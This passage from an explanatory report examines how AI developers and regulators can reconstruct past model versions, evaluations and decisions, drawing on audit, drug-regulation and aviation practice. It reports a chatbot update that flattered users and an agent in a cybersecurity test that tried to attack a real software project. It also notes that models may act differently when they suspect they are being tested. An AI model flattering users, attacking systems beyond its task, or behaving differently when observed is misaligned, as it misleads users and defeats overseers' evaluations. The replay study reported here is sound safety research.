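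The company then rewrote the routines so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines, or 42 after some improvement. The developers of SGLang, another program for running models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version later that month.

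Rounding can also affect scores. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a small reasoning model at temperature zero, changing only the batch size and the number and type of chips. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. An early difference can grow larger over a longer chain of thought.

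Developers can use the new routines for future tests, but the routines don't help reproduce an answer that an ordinary server gave in 2025. To repeat that answer exactly, an engineer would need the same chips, software and batch sizes, and hardly anyone would have thought to record the batch sizes.

### Comparing an old score with a new one

A reviewer therefore shouldn't expect a rerun to match exactly, and needs to know how large a difference is normal. Suppose Tamarisk's test used 500 independent requests. With a refusal rate of 94%, the standard error of the score is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 500), or about 1.1 percentage points. Two runs under the same conditions would differ by no more than about three points 95% of the time. A new score of 92% would be consistent with the launch document, while 85% would suggest that the conditions had changed or the original figure was wrong.

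Comparing individual answers is more informative than comparing totals. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 old HELM tests on three open models and compared the results with the published ones question by question. In three of the 42 comparisons, they couldn't match any questions. All three used the same test, for which HELM picks 1,000 pairs of products at random from a table. A newer version of a data-handling package had changed the order of the table's rows, so the same code, data and random seed selected 1,000 different pairs. HELM gave these the same question numbers as the old ones. Batzner and colleagues noticed the change because they matched questions by hashes of their text. If they had matched by number, they would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

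On another test, the published score for the model Pythia was zero, but the rerun produced a low score above zero. The published answers were all empty. Lower-level files showed that the model had written answers, but each began with a line break, which the settings treated as the end of the answer. The original run had apparently gone through a commercial service, while the rerun used different software on the researchers' own machines. The saved results didn't record the service, so the researchers had to infer this from HELM's runtime files and source code.

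Ordinary randomness explained a third group of differences. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right, two independent runs agree on that question with probability:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

On a test of factual knowledge at a high temperature, old and new scores agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. Sampling alone could produce this result, because two independent runs on a question that a model gets right 4% of the time will receive the same score about 92% of the time. A few smaller differences remained, and the evidence couldn't show whether they came from the chips, the software or something else.

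Tamarisk's evaluation team has updated its harness several times since the launch, but it should be able to restore the June 2025 version from the code history. To rerun the test, it also needs the original questions and the checkpoint it tested. If the raw answers survive, staff can regrade them by hand instead. Otherwise, the company may also need the original grader model, which may no longer exist if another company supplied it.

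### When a developer retires a model

When a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer rerun tests that used it as subject or grader. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing code. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that about a hundred academic papers relied on it. After complaints, OpenAI offered researchers continued access, but the episode showed how little control they had over access to a model their work depended on.

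The developer may still have the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the models' possible welfare. Storing weights costs much less than keeping an old model in service, which ties up expensive chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

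However, the company didn't promise outsiders access to retired models, and its commitment doesn't cover training checkpoints, system prompts, filters or the software that ran the model. A company that restores five-year-old weights on new chips with new software will have something very close to the old model, but not a copy of the old product.

### What a deployed version consists of

A deployed version includes the weights, system prompt, safety filters, routing (the rules that decide which server or model handles a request) and the serving code that runs the model. A company can change any of these without changing the product name, so the model name in a customer's log is weak evidence of which version handled a request.

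*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers replace the weights behind a model name without telling anyone. It also found that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, could by default send requests for one model to versions compressed to different degrees.

In 2025, three companies each published an account of what had gone wrong with a deployed chatbot. The fault was in a different part of the system each time, which affected how much each company could establish.

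OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. On 2 May, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI needed only about a week to work out what it had changed and how it had decided to release the update. The changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Standard tests and a small user trial had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

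OpenAI was less sure about the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked helpful may together have weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Confirming this would require training versions of the model without each change, and OpenAI reported no such experiment. Its release checks also didn't include a flattery test, so it had no earlier score to compare. A company that has kept the weights of both the old and new versions can fill that gap later by writing a test and running it on each.

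From early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* on 17 September, six weeks after the first of the three faults began. The model's weights had not changed, so comparing their hashes would not have revealed the faults.

| Fault | Began | First fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs |
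| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | 2 September | Stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an English answer |
| Compiler bug | 25 August | 4 September | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token |

Anthropic could measure the routing error precisely. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and, after a routine change to how servers shared the load, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. To calculate these figures, the company would have needed records of where each request went.

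Anthropic had much more trouble with the content of the answers. Its privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, so staff often couldn't see the bad answers they were trying to explain. Its tests also failed to show the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether a debugging tool was running. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there only as a precaution. Anthropic therefore doesn't know whether the bug ever affected Sonnet 4's users, even though it investigated within weeks and still had all the software.

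On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI announced that someone had altered Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process.

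A prompt is a short text, and a system that stores it can easily log who edits it and when. This is probably why xAI found the cause so quickly. But its statement didn't include the altered text, the name of the person who made the change or their motive. Outsiders could check the timing because Grok's replies were public, but they had to take xAI's word that nobody had authorised the change.

xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. This gives outsiders a dated copy, although only of what the company chooses to upload. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI gave a fuller account. It reported that a faulty update had been active for 16 hours, and it quoted the instructions responsible, which it had identified by running experiments with different versions of the prompt.

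No outside reviewer checked any of the three accounts against the companies' files before publication. All three companies were also investigating recent events, while the people and machines involved were still in place, whereas Tamarisk has to look back almost sixteen months.

The developer should be able to identify the weights it was using on 14 August 2025 from its release tickets, and the serving code from its code history. The system prompt is harder to identify because staff could edit it through a web page without a ticket. The database behind that page, or its backups, may contain old versions. If backups from 10 and 17 August contain the same prompt, that prompt was probably in use on the 14th, though someone could have changed it and changed it back. Users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its instructions and post them online, so an outside copy may exist.

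### Replaying a recorded scenario

If a full transcript of an incident survives, investigators can put the model back into a similar situation and see what it does. AISI did this after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model would have acted differently with better information about its target.

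The researchers first cut the transcript just before a key event, such as when the model was about to submit malicious code. They then summarized everything up to that point, using the same procedure the original test had used to keep long tasks within the model's memory. Next they edited the summary, for example by adding evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

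The researchers let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. The model had no internet access, and a simulator made up plausible responses to its commands based on the original transcripts. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly who the maintainer was and whether an attack was within the rules. They repeated all this with different random combinations of edits, and classified the model's actions and written reasoning.

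Because the researchers control the edits, they can estimate how much a piece of information affects the model's behaviour. A transcript alone can't show this, since it records only what happened with the information the model had. But the method requires unusually good records and access, including the complete transcript, the model's full reasoning, and the model itself with its cybersecurity filters switched off. Anthropic and AISI had to agree on which researchers could read the unredacted transcripts.

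A replay differs from the original event because the model continues from an edited summary instead of its own full history, and the simulator may respond differently from a real website. A model that notices these differences may change its behavior because it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replay for this reason. They also note that test rules would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's instructions, so a model might treat a warning in a summary differently. For some models, the comparison between what they did and what they answered also depended on how the researchers worded the question.

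The replay also couldn't show why the model had come to behave as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that its safety training had worked less well on long tasks than on direct questions, but testing this would have required detailed information about the training.

### Crash data that Tesla said it could not find

A record may still exist even if the developer says it can't find it. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs wanted the data the car had recorded just before the collision, and Tesla said it couldn't find it.

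The plaintiffs' experts obtained a copy of the storage from the car's Autopilot computer. In 2024, a hacker known as greentheonly examined it for them and found the missing data, *The Washington Post* reported the following year. Traces on the computer also showed that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the package on its servers, where it had been for about five years. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but hadn't hidden anything.

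In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The recovered data helped show what Autopilot had detected and whether it had warned the driver.

Small traces of a file, such as its name, hash or upload confirmation, can therefore be enough to restart a search that the company has given up. A reviewer who hears that a log no longer exists can ask for the deletion record, the backup catalogue and the list of outside services that received copies. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* also had a piece of hardware that Tesla didn't control. Chatbots run on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the nearest equivalents are a business customer's own logs, a cloud provider's records and the conversation on the user's phone.

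## How much weight should records written afterwards carry?

After Tamarisk has searched its archives and questioned its engineers, someone has to write up the results for the regulator. That person will be writing in December 2026 about April 2025, knowing that a user received dangerous advice and that the findings may cost the company money. Auditors, drug makers and accident investigators have handled documents like this for decades. They accept late records under certain conditions, some of which would suit AI developers better than others.

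### Additions to a finished audit file

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215* requires an audit file to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand, without asking the team, what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

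For AI, the outsider would be a machine learning engineer from another company who opens Tamarisk's folder on the 94% refusal rate. The folder would pass if it held the questions, the harness version, the raw answers and a dated review, but not if it held only a slide showing the number, even if many people at Tamarisk could explain it.

Auditors have to assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report. According to the Federal Register (2024), the limit used to be 45 days. The shorter limit applied to the largest firms first, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to the rest a year later. Bramwell notes in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the change leaves less opportunity for improper alteration. After the deadline nobody may remove anything from the file, which the firm must keep for seven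 years. People may still add to it if they state the date, who prepared the addition and why.

If a file doesn't show that the team carried out a necessary check, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that it did. The PCAOB doesn't accept an oral explanation alone, although one may clarify written evidence. Under this rule, Tamarisk's remaining engineer could explain what a calendar entry called "reward sync" was about, but couldn't establish an approval from memory.

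The file must also include information that contradicts the auditor's conclusions on significant matters, and any disagreements within the team about them. A developer reconstructing a controversial decision may be tempted to leave this material out.

In February 2025 the PCAOB (2025) announced a settled case against Heber Maughan, an audit partner who had created, changed and backdated papers months after the deadline. Maughan gave inspectors the altered files for five audits without disclosing the changes. When investigators opened a case, Maughan gave them the same files and altered files for three more audits, with some changes made over two years late. The PCAOB permanently barred Maughan from working with registered audit firms and imposed a fine of $10,000 instead of $75,000 because Maughan could not afford the full amount. Maughan neither admitted nor denied the findings.

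AS 1215 would have let Maughan add new papers months late if they carried their true dates. Those dates would have shown that the original files were incomplete, but inspectors could have judged the papers as late additions. The false dates made the papers worthless and cast doubt on everything else in the files.

The audit rules don't transfer perfectly to AI. An audit ends on a known day, but a chatbot keeps changing, so a developer would need a separate cut-off for each release. A permanent bar is also a serious threat to auditors because they need the PCAOB's permission to work for listed companies, whereas AI engineers don't need a licence to work.

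### Medicines and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects drug manufacturers' data to meet five criteria, known as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. In its 2018 guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, the agency accepts a true copy in place of an original, but it rejects noting results on scrap paper, copying them into a notebook and throwing the paper away. By the same logic, the original record of Tamarisk's reward meeting would be an engineer's scribbled notes rather than a page someone typed up from them.

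Drug regulations require staff to document production steps as they perform them, so a late entry can't fully comply. Companies' procedures usually require staff to mark the entry as late, sign it with the current date, give the date of the event and explain the delay. An inspector can then see both what the employee says happened and that they recorded it late. A machine printout may support the entry, but the signature alone doesn't.

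This system would suit an evaluation run, which follows fixed steps, much like the manufacture of a batch of tablets. It would suit exploratory research less well. If an engineer tries forty reward settings in a week and has to fill in a form for each, they will probably write the same reason in the same words on most of them.

Even in regulated industries, manufacturers often submit poor files. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mader, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined traceability in ten submissions prepared for FDA review. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow a safety hazard to the requirement that addresses it, then to the design and the test. The paper reported nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to assess safety in good time. Ten submissions are too few for a reliable failure rate, but seminar notes from Dagstuhl, a German computer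 science centre, describe a similar gap between guidelines and practice in the car, aviation, medical and space industries.

Manufacturers in these industries know that a regulator will read their files, so they can plan them from the start. A developer that starts connecting its tests to its safety claims only after a regulator contacts it has a harder job, because some of the people and files will be gone.

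### Lost, or never made?

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use as an exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing before the flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it.

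Boeing's procedures required a record of the plug's removal, but the company couldn't find one. The record of the rivet repair survived, as did a photograph that Boeing staff had attached to a text message about restoring the cabin interior. The photograph showed the plug closed again, with no bolts in the three visible positions. It is a good example of a by-product trace because nobody took it to document the bolts.

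In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to senators that investigators still didn't know who had opened and closed the plug. Investigators had also asked for security camera footage, but the system had recorded over it. Boeing's working hypothesis about the removal record, by contrast, was that nobody had ever created it.

The lost footage shows only that the cameras stored video for a short time, but the missing removal record contributed to the accident, because the paperwork was supposed to ensure that someone put the bolts back. In its 2025 report, the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process consistently.

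The more reliably an archive keeps the records it receives, the more confidently a reviewer can conclude that a missing record was never made. Suppose staff fail to create a required record 10% of the time, and the archive loses 1% of those they do create. Of 1,000 required records, 100 will be missing because nobody made them and 9 because the archive lost them, so there is a 92% chance that a missing record never existed. If the archive instead loses 30%, it will lose 270 records, and the chance falls to 27%.

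If Tamarisk's ticket system keeps every release approval, a missing ticket for an August 2025 change is good evidence that nobody filed one. But a missing chat message from April 2025 is not evidence that nobody sent it, because the program has deleted all messages from that month.

### What a gap proves in law

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies if a company had a duty to keep information for a current or expected lawsuit, didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair that harm, but no more than necessary. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before presuming that the lost information was unfavourable, telling the jury to presume so, or deciding the case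 against the company.

Some courts used to allow the presumption for mere negligence. The committee that rewrote the rule in 2015 rejected this because a careless company may lose evidence that would have helped it. For example, a badly configured deletion schedule removes good and bad evidence alike. People who destroy a file on purpose probably think it would hurt them, so intent matters a lot in disputes such as the newspapers' request for sanctions against OpenAI.

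Rule 37(e) covers only information that once existed. If nobody at Tamarisk wrote down the reason for the reward change, no record of it could have been lost, and the rule doesn't apply. A company that fears lawsuits could cynically conclude that writing less is safer.

The 2005 US rule on research misconduct, which covered work funded by the Public Health Service, allowed a lack of adequate research records to count as evidence of misconduct if a scientist had the opportunity to keep them and didn't. Investigators had to show that the scientist acted at least recklessly and departed significantly from accepted practice in the field. The 2024 revision, which institutions had to apply from January 2026, is narrower. Missing records now count against scientists who knowingly destroy them after learning of an allegation, or who say they have them but refuse to provide them.

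The older version gave people a reason to keep records before anyone accused them, which would be useful for AI too, but it depended on accepted practice. Laboratories have kept notebooks for generations, whereas AI developers haven't yet settled what a normal record of a reward change looks like, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that Tamarisk departed from the norm.

### Interviews after the outcome is known

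If the files contain no reason, Tamarisk will have to rely on its engineers' memories, which may have changed since they learned of the complaint. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall their estimates, and reported the results in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

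Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it would. The effect is modest, but it tends to push witnesses in the same direction, so interviewing more of them doesn't cancel it out.

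People sometimes show the opposite pattern when an outcome hurts them personally. Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor found in 1991 that workers who had lost their jobs in a layoff considered it less foreseeable than other people did. At Tamarisk, an engineer who had doubts about the reward might sincerely remember giving a clearer warning than they did, while the manager who approved it might just as sincerely remember the outcome as unforeseeable.

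Reviewers are prone to hindsight bias too. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Of those judging in advance, 24% said it should. Of those told that the flood had occurred, 57% judged the city negligent for not taking the precautions. A regulator who already knows that a user was harmed could similarly overestimate how obvious the danger was in April 2025.

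An interviewer should first ask what people did, then what they expected. Answers to "Who was at the meeting?" and "Which chart did you look at?" can be checked, but the outcome has already influenced how people answer "Did you think it was risky?" It also helps to show witnesses only documents from before the decision, and to record their answers before they read the company's draft account.

Asking people why things might have turned out differently may also reduce hindsight bias. Hal Arkes and colleagues found in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988) that neuropsychologists showed less of it after listing a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right. Tamarisk could ask its engineers why the new reward might have worked well, and the regulator's staff could do the same exercise.

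### Assurance levels for AI audits

AI has no equivalent of AS 1215 yet, but Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how far readers should trust an audit. The cost figures are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors rely on | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system, and largely the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
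| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records, interviews and repeated tests | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access, and reviews of major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

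The weight of a late account would depend heavily on the audit's assurance level. An AAL-1 auditor would mostly have to accept Tamarisk's written explanation of the 94% figure. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the tests and compare release checklists with what staff say happened, and could find that the company had published only its best result. But Brundage and colleagues assume that auditors at this level trust the company not to deceive them actively, so they could miss a careful forgery.

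From AAL-3 upwards, auditors watch major decisions as they happen, so they rarely need a reconstruction. No one can get this kind of assurance retroactively. Even if Tamarisk hired the best auditors tomorrow, they would have to review April 2025 much as an AAL-2 auditor does, by sampling what is left.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and considered AAL-4 not yet feasible. They also recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Unlike Rule 37(e), this doesn't require proof of intent. The consequence is also less drastic, because an auditor who can't see something only has to withhold approval, while a court has to decide who wins. But the recommendation concerns material that a company refuses to show. Companies that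 honestly report they no longer have a record need to be treated differently, or they would have little reason to admit the loss.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it used to. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In length and access, the assessment was closest to AAL-2.

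METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. This estimate is partly a reconstruction, because it depends on how fast the company was moving before anyone was measuring that for this purpose. Ordinary dated records helped with the reconstruction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR used the day each model became available to most employees, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

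Staff impressions were much less useful. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Someone can write code 12 times faster and still wait as long as before for a training run to finish, so the two figures measure different things. METR gave the polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. If current impressions are this unreliable, a reviewer should be even more careful with impressions that are eighteen months old.

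METR could also compare what Anthropic had published with what it had written privately. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public and private versions of Anthropic's report dated from the same time, so fading memory does not explain the difference between them. A record written at the time can also mislead if its author wrote it for the public.

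Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

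Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends showing some safety information only to evaluators, who publish their conclusions, because the information would help malicious users or competitors. Financial audits are similar in that shareholders don't see the auditor's papers, but the PCAOB can inspect those papers and punish an auditor who altered them. No comparable body checks METR's files, and METR reports that even the people who saw the evidence found several plausible interpretations of much of it.

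METR did disclose some weaknesses in the process, so readers can at least take them into account. Bot Mutiny notes that before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra also points out that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A shareholder who reads "the accounts are fair" knows roughly which tests the auditor applied. Readers of an AI assessment know much less about the methods, so they lose more when material is redacted.

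### Is a labelled reconstruction better than silence?

The best argument for accepting reconstructions is that if regulators gave late records no weight, a company with a gap in its files could only stay silent or fake an old record. An account labelled as a reconstruction also gives a reviewer names, dates and file locations to check. Bandy and Vincent's later description of BookCorpus corrected the creators' count of the books.

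Critics can answer that people who write accounts afterwards already know which story they need. These writers can search the archive until they find a supporting email and leave the rest unread. Lawyers may edit the draft. The result may be neater than any genuine record from the time, and a busy reviewer may therefore think it more reliable than it is. Teams also have less reason to keep records as they work if a good account written later is nearly as useful.

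This objection is much stronger for motives than for events. If Tamarisk writes that the weight on users' ratings rose on 9 April 2025, anyone with the code history can check it. If it writes instead that the team wanted to "respond better to users' needs", hardly any surviving file could contradict it. Labelling the explanation with the date it was written stops readers from mistaking it for an old one, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

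An account deserves more weight if it leads to evidence that its author hadn't seen. Suppose the remaining engineer recalls a meeting with an outside contractor on 8 April, and the contractor's calendar later confirms it. The engineer could not have fitted the story to that calendar. If the engineer had read the calendar first, the match would show very little.

### Checking a late account

An external reviewer can combine these professions' rules into a few practical tests:

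- The document gives the date of writing, the author, the reason for writing it, and the author's part in the events.
- Each important statement names its source, so that a reader can distinguish a server log from someone's memory.
- Sources that supposedly confirm each other are independent.
- The author explains the method, including which archives staff searched, how many times they repeated a test, and what witnesses had read before their interviews.
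- The document includes evidence against its own conclusions.
- It lists what is missing and says whether someone lost it, deleted it or never made it, and when.

A second witness's account can add much more weight if it is independent of the first. Suppose a witness is four times as likely to name a certain manager as the approver if that manager did approve the change. A reviewer who starts at even odds should be 80% confident after one such witness and 94% confident after a second, independent one, because the odds multiply to 16 to 1. If the second witness only repeats what the first one told them, the reviewer should stay at 80%.

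A note from Tamarisk that passed these tests might read as follows:

> An engineer who joined this year and took no part in the decision wrote this record on 14 December 2026, at the regulator's request. The code history shows that engineer A's account raised the weight of users' ratings on 9 April 2025, and that engineer B's account accepted the change that day. A calendar entry shows a meeting on 8 April with five invitees. B, interviewed before seeing these files, recalls that the head of post-training approved the change at that meeting. We found no document that confirms or contradicts this. Chat messages from that month expired in April 2026 under the normal schedule. We searched email, tickets and review comments and found no stated reason for the change. A and C have left and have not replied.

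This note is more useful to the regulator than a confident two-page memo, though much less impressive. The regulator can rely on its account of the change and the date almost as much as on the code history. The evidence for the approval is one person's memory, which the regulator can test by questioning the other people invited to the meeting. The note gives no reason for the change, so if the company supplies one next month, the regulator should ask where it came from.

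## What has to be logged in advance?

Tamarisk's note to the regulator has gaps because nobody made certain records in 2025, or because routine deletion removed them. Making and keeping them would have taken a few hours of staff time and some disk space. No company can log everything, so the records worth making in advance are those that a reviewer is likely to want and that nobody could work out later from what was kept. Engineers can regenerate a lot of other information on request. For example, they can recount duplicates if the training data survives, or write and run a new test if the weights survive.

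### A minimum set of records

The table applies this rule to the losses and disputes described so far.

| Stage | Record | When to capture it | Why nobody can rebuild it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A list of all documents, each with its source, collection date and hash | When the team fixes a version of the dataset | Websites change, and a dataset's name doesn't identify its contents |
| Data | What the filters removed, and why the team accepted or rejected each source | When the filter runs or the team decides | Rejected data has no effect on the weights |
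| Data | What staff deleted, with the date, the reason and the approver | Before the deletion | Afterwards, outsiders can't distinguish tidying from concealment |
| Training | The code that ran, including unsaved edits, the settings in force, and the data's version and order | At the start and at each restart | The saved code and settings file may differ from what ran |
| Training | Hashes of all checkpoints, and copies of some | During the run | Training again usually gives different weights, and the final model doesn't show when a behaviour appeared |
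| Training | The purpose of a change, the rejected options, any objections and the approver | Before anyone sees the result | Several motives fit the same code change, and hindsight distorts memory |
| Evaluation | The checkpoint's hash, the exact prompts, the raw answers, and the versions and settings of the harness and grader | During every run, including failed ones | Software changes, and suppliers withdraw models |
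| Evaluation | Why the team published this result, and what weaknesses it knew of | At sign-off | A published score looks the same after one attempt or ten |
| Deployment | The weights' hash, system prompt, filters, routing and serving code | At every change, including emergency edits | The product name stays the same while the parts change |
| Deployment | Who approved the change, why, and what warnings they had | Before the change goes live | An account name shows who made the edit, not who decided |
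| Deployment | The time of each request and the configuration that answered it | At each request | Without this link, nobody can connect an answer to a version |

The written reasons can be short. An entry of the following kind would have answered the regulator's question about the reward:

> 8 April 2025. We plan to raise the weight of users' ratings from 10% to 25% because testers find the answers curt. We rejected 15% as too small to measure. C objects that users may reward answers they want to hear, including on health. The head of post-training approves, on condition that we test for flattery before release.

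It takes five minutes to write.

### How two published proposals compare

Ojewale and colleagues' framework covers nearly everything in the table and adds some useful entries, such as who could reverse a deployment, and waivers that let a team depart from a normal safeguard for a limited time or purpose. All events use shared identifiers for model, dataset and deployment, so a reviewer can trace a released model back to its data.

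For each decision, the framework records the owner, the reason, what the decision applies to, any conditions, and links to supporting documents. It has no field for rejected options or objections, though a team could add one. It deliberately omits some technical detail about deployed systems, on the grounds that a reviewer doesn't need "every low-level knob". This is risky, since Anthropic's faults of August 2025 were in routing, a server's configuration and a compiler. The framework's sample software saves a training run's settings and latest scores but not the raw answers, so a company would still need the harness's own log for those.

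In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft standard, AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It provides voluntary templates that companies can use to describe datasets and models to the public. Under the draft, internal files are expected to be more thorough.

A developer could follow the NIST templates and still have few of the records in the table. The training procedure, the data's chain of custody, a signed list of the data's hashes and the log of later changes are all optional. The draft doesn't cover whole AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. That excludes system prompts and safety filters, so the regulator couldn't learn from a completed template what instructions Tamarisk's model had on 14 August 2025.

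The draft's advice on timing is more useful. It advises organisations not to leave documentation until the model is nearly finished, and suggests that experts summarise their technical work as they do it. It also recommends writing partial internal documents at milestones, to be combined later. Those partial documents would be contemporaneous records, unlike the finished public document.

### How to make a log hard to alter

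A log is much less useful in a dispute if the developer could have rewritten it. In Ojewale and colleagues' software, each entry contains a hash computed from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute entry 501's hash. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute the hashes of entry 500 and every entry after it.

A company that controls the whole log can get around this by quickly recomputing every later hash. It can also delete the last few entries without breaking the chain. An outsider who already holds a recent hash can detect both changes, so the company could send its latest hash to its auditor or a timestamping service once a day. The hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing readable about the log, but any later change to the entries it covers would produce a mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues also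 suggest storage that prevents overwriting and a separate digital signature for each person or organisation that adds entries.

A hash chain suits events that happen in sequence. For a large collection of files, a hash tree works better because a developer can use it to prove that one file was in the collection without showing the others.

Suppose Tamarisk's dataset has 10,000 files. A program computes a 32-byte hash of each file, groups the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which leaves 5,000. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. If a level has an odd number of hashes, the program pairs the last one with a copy of itself. The number of hashes falls in 14 steps:

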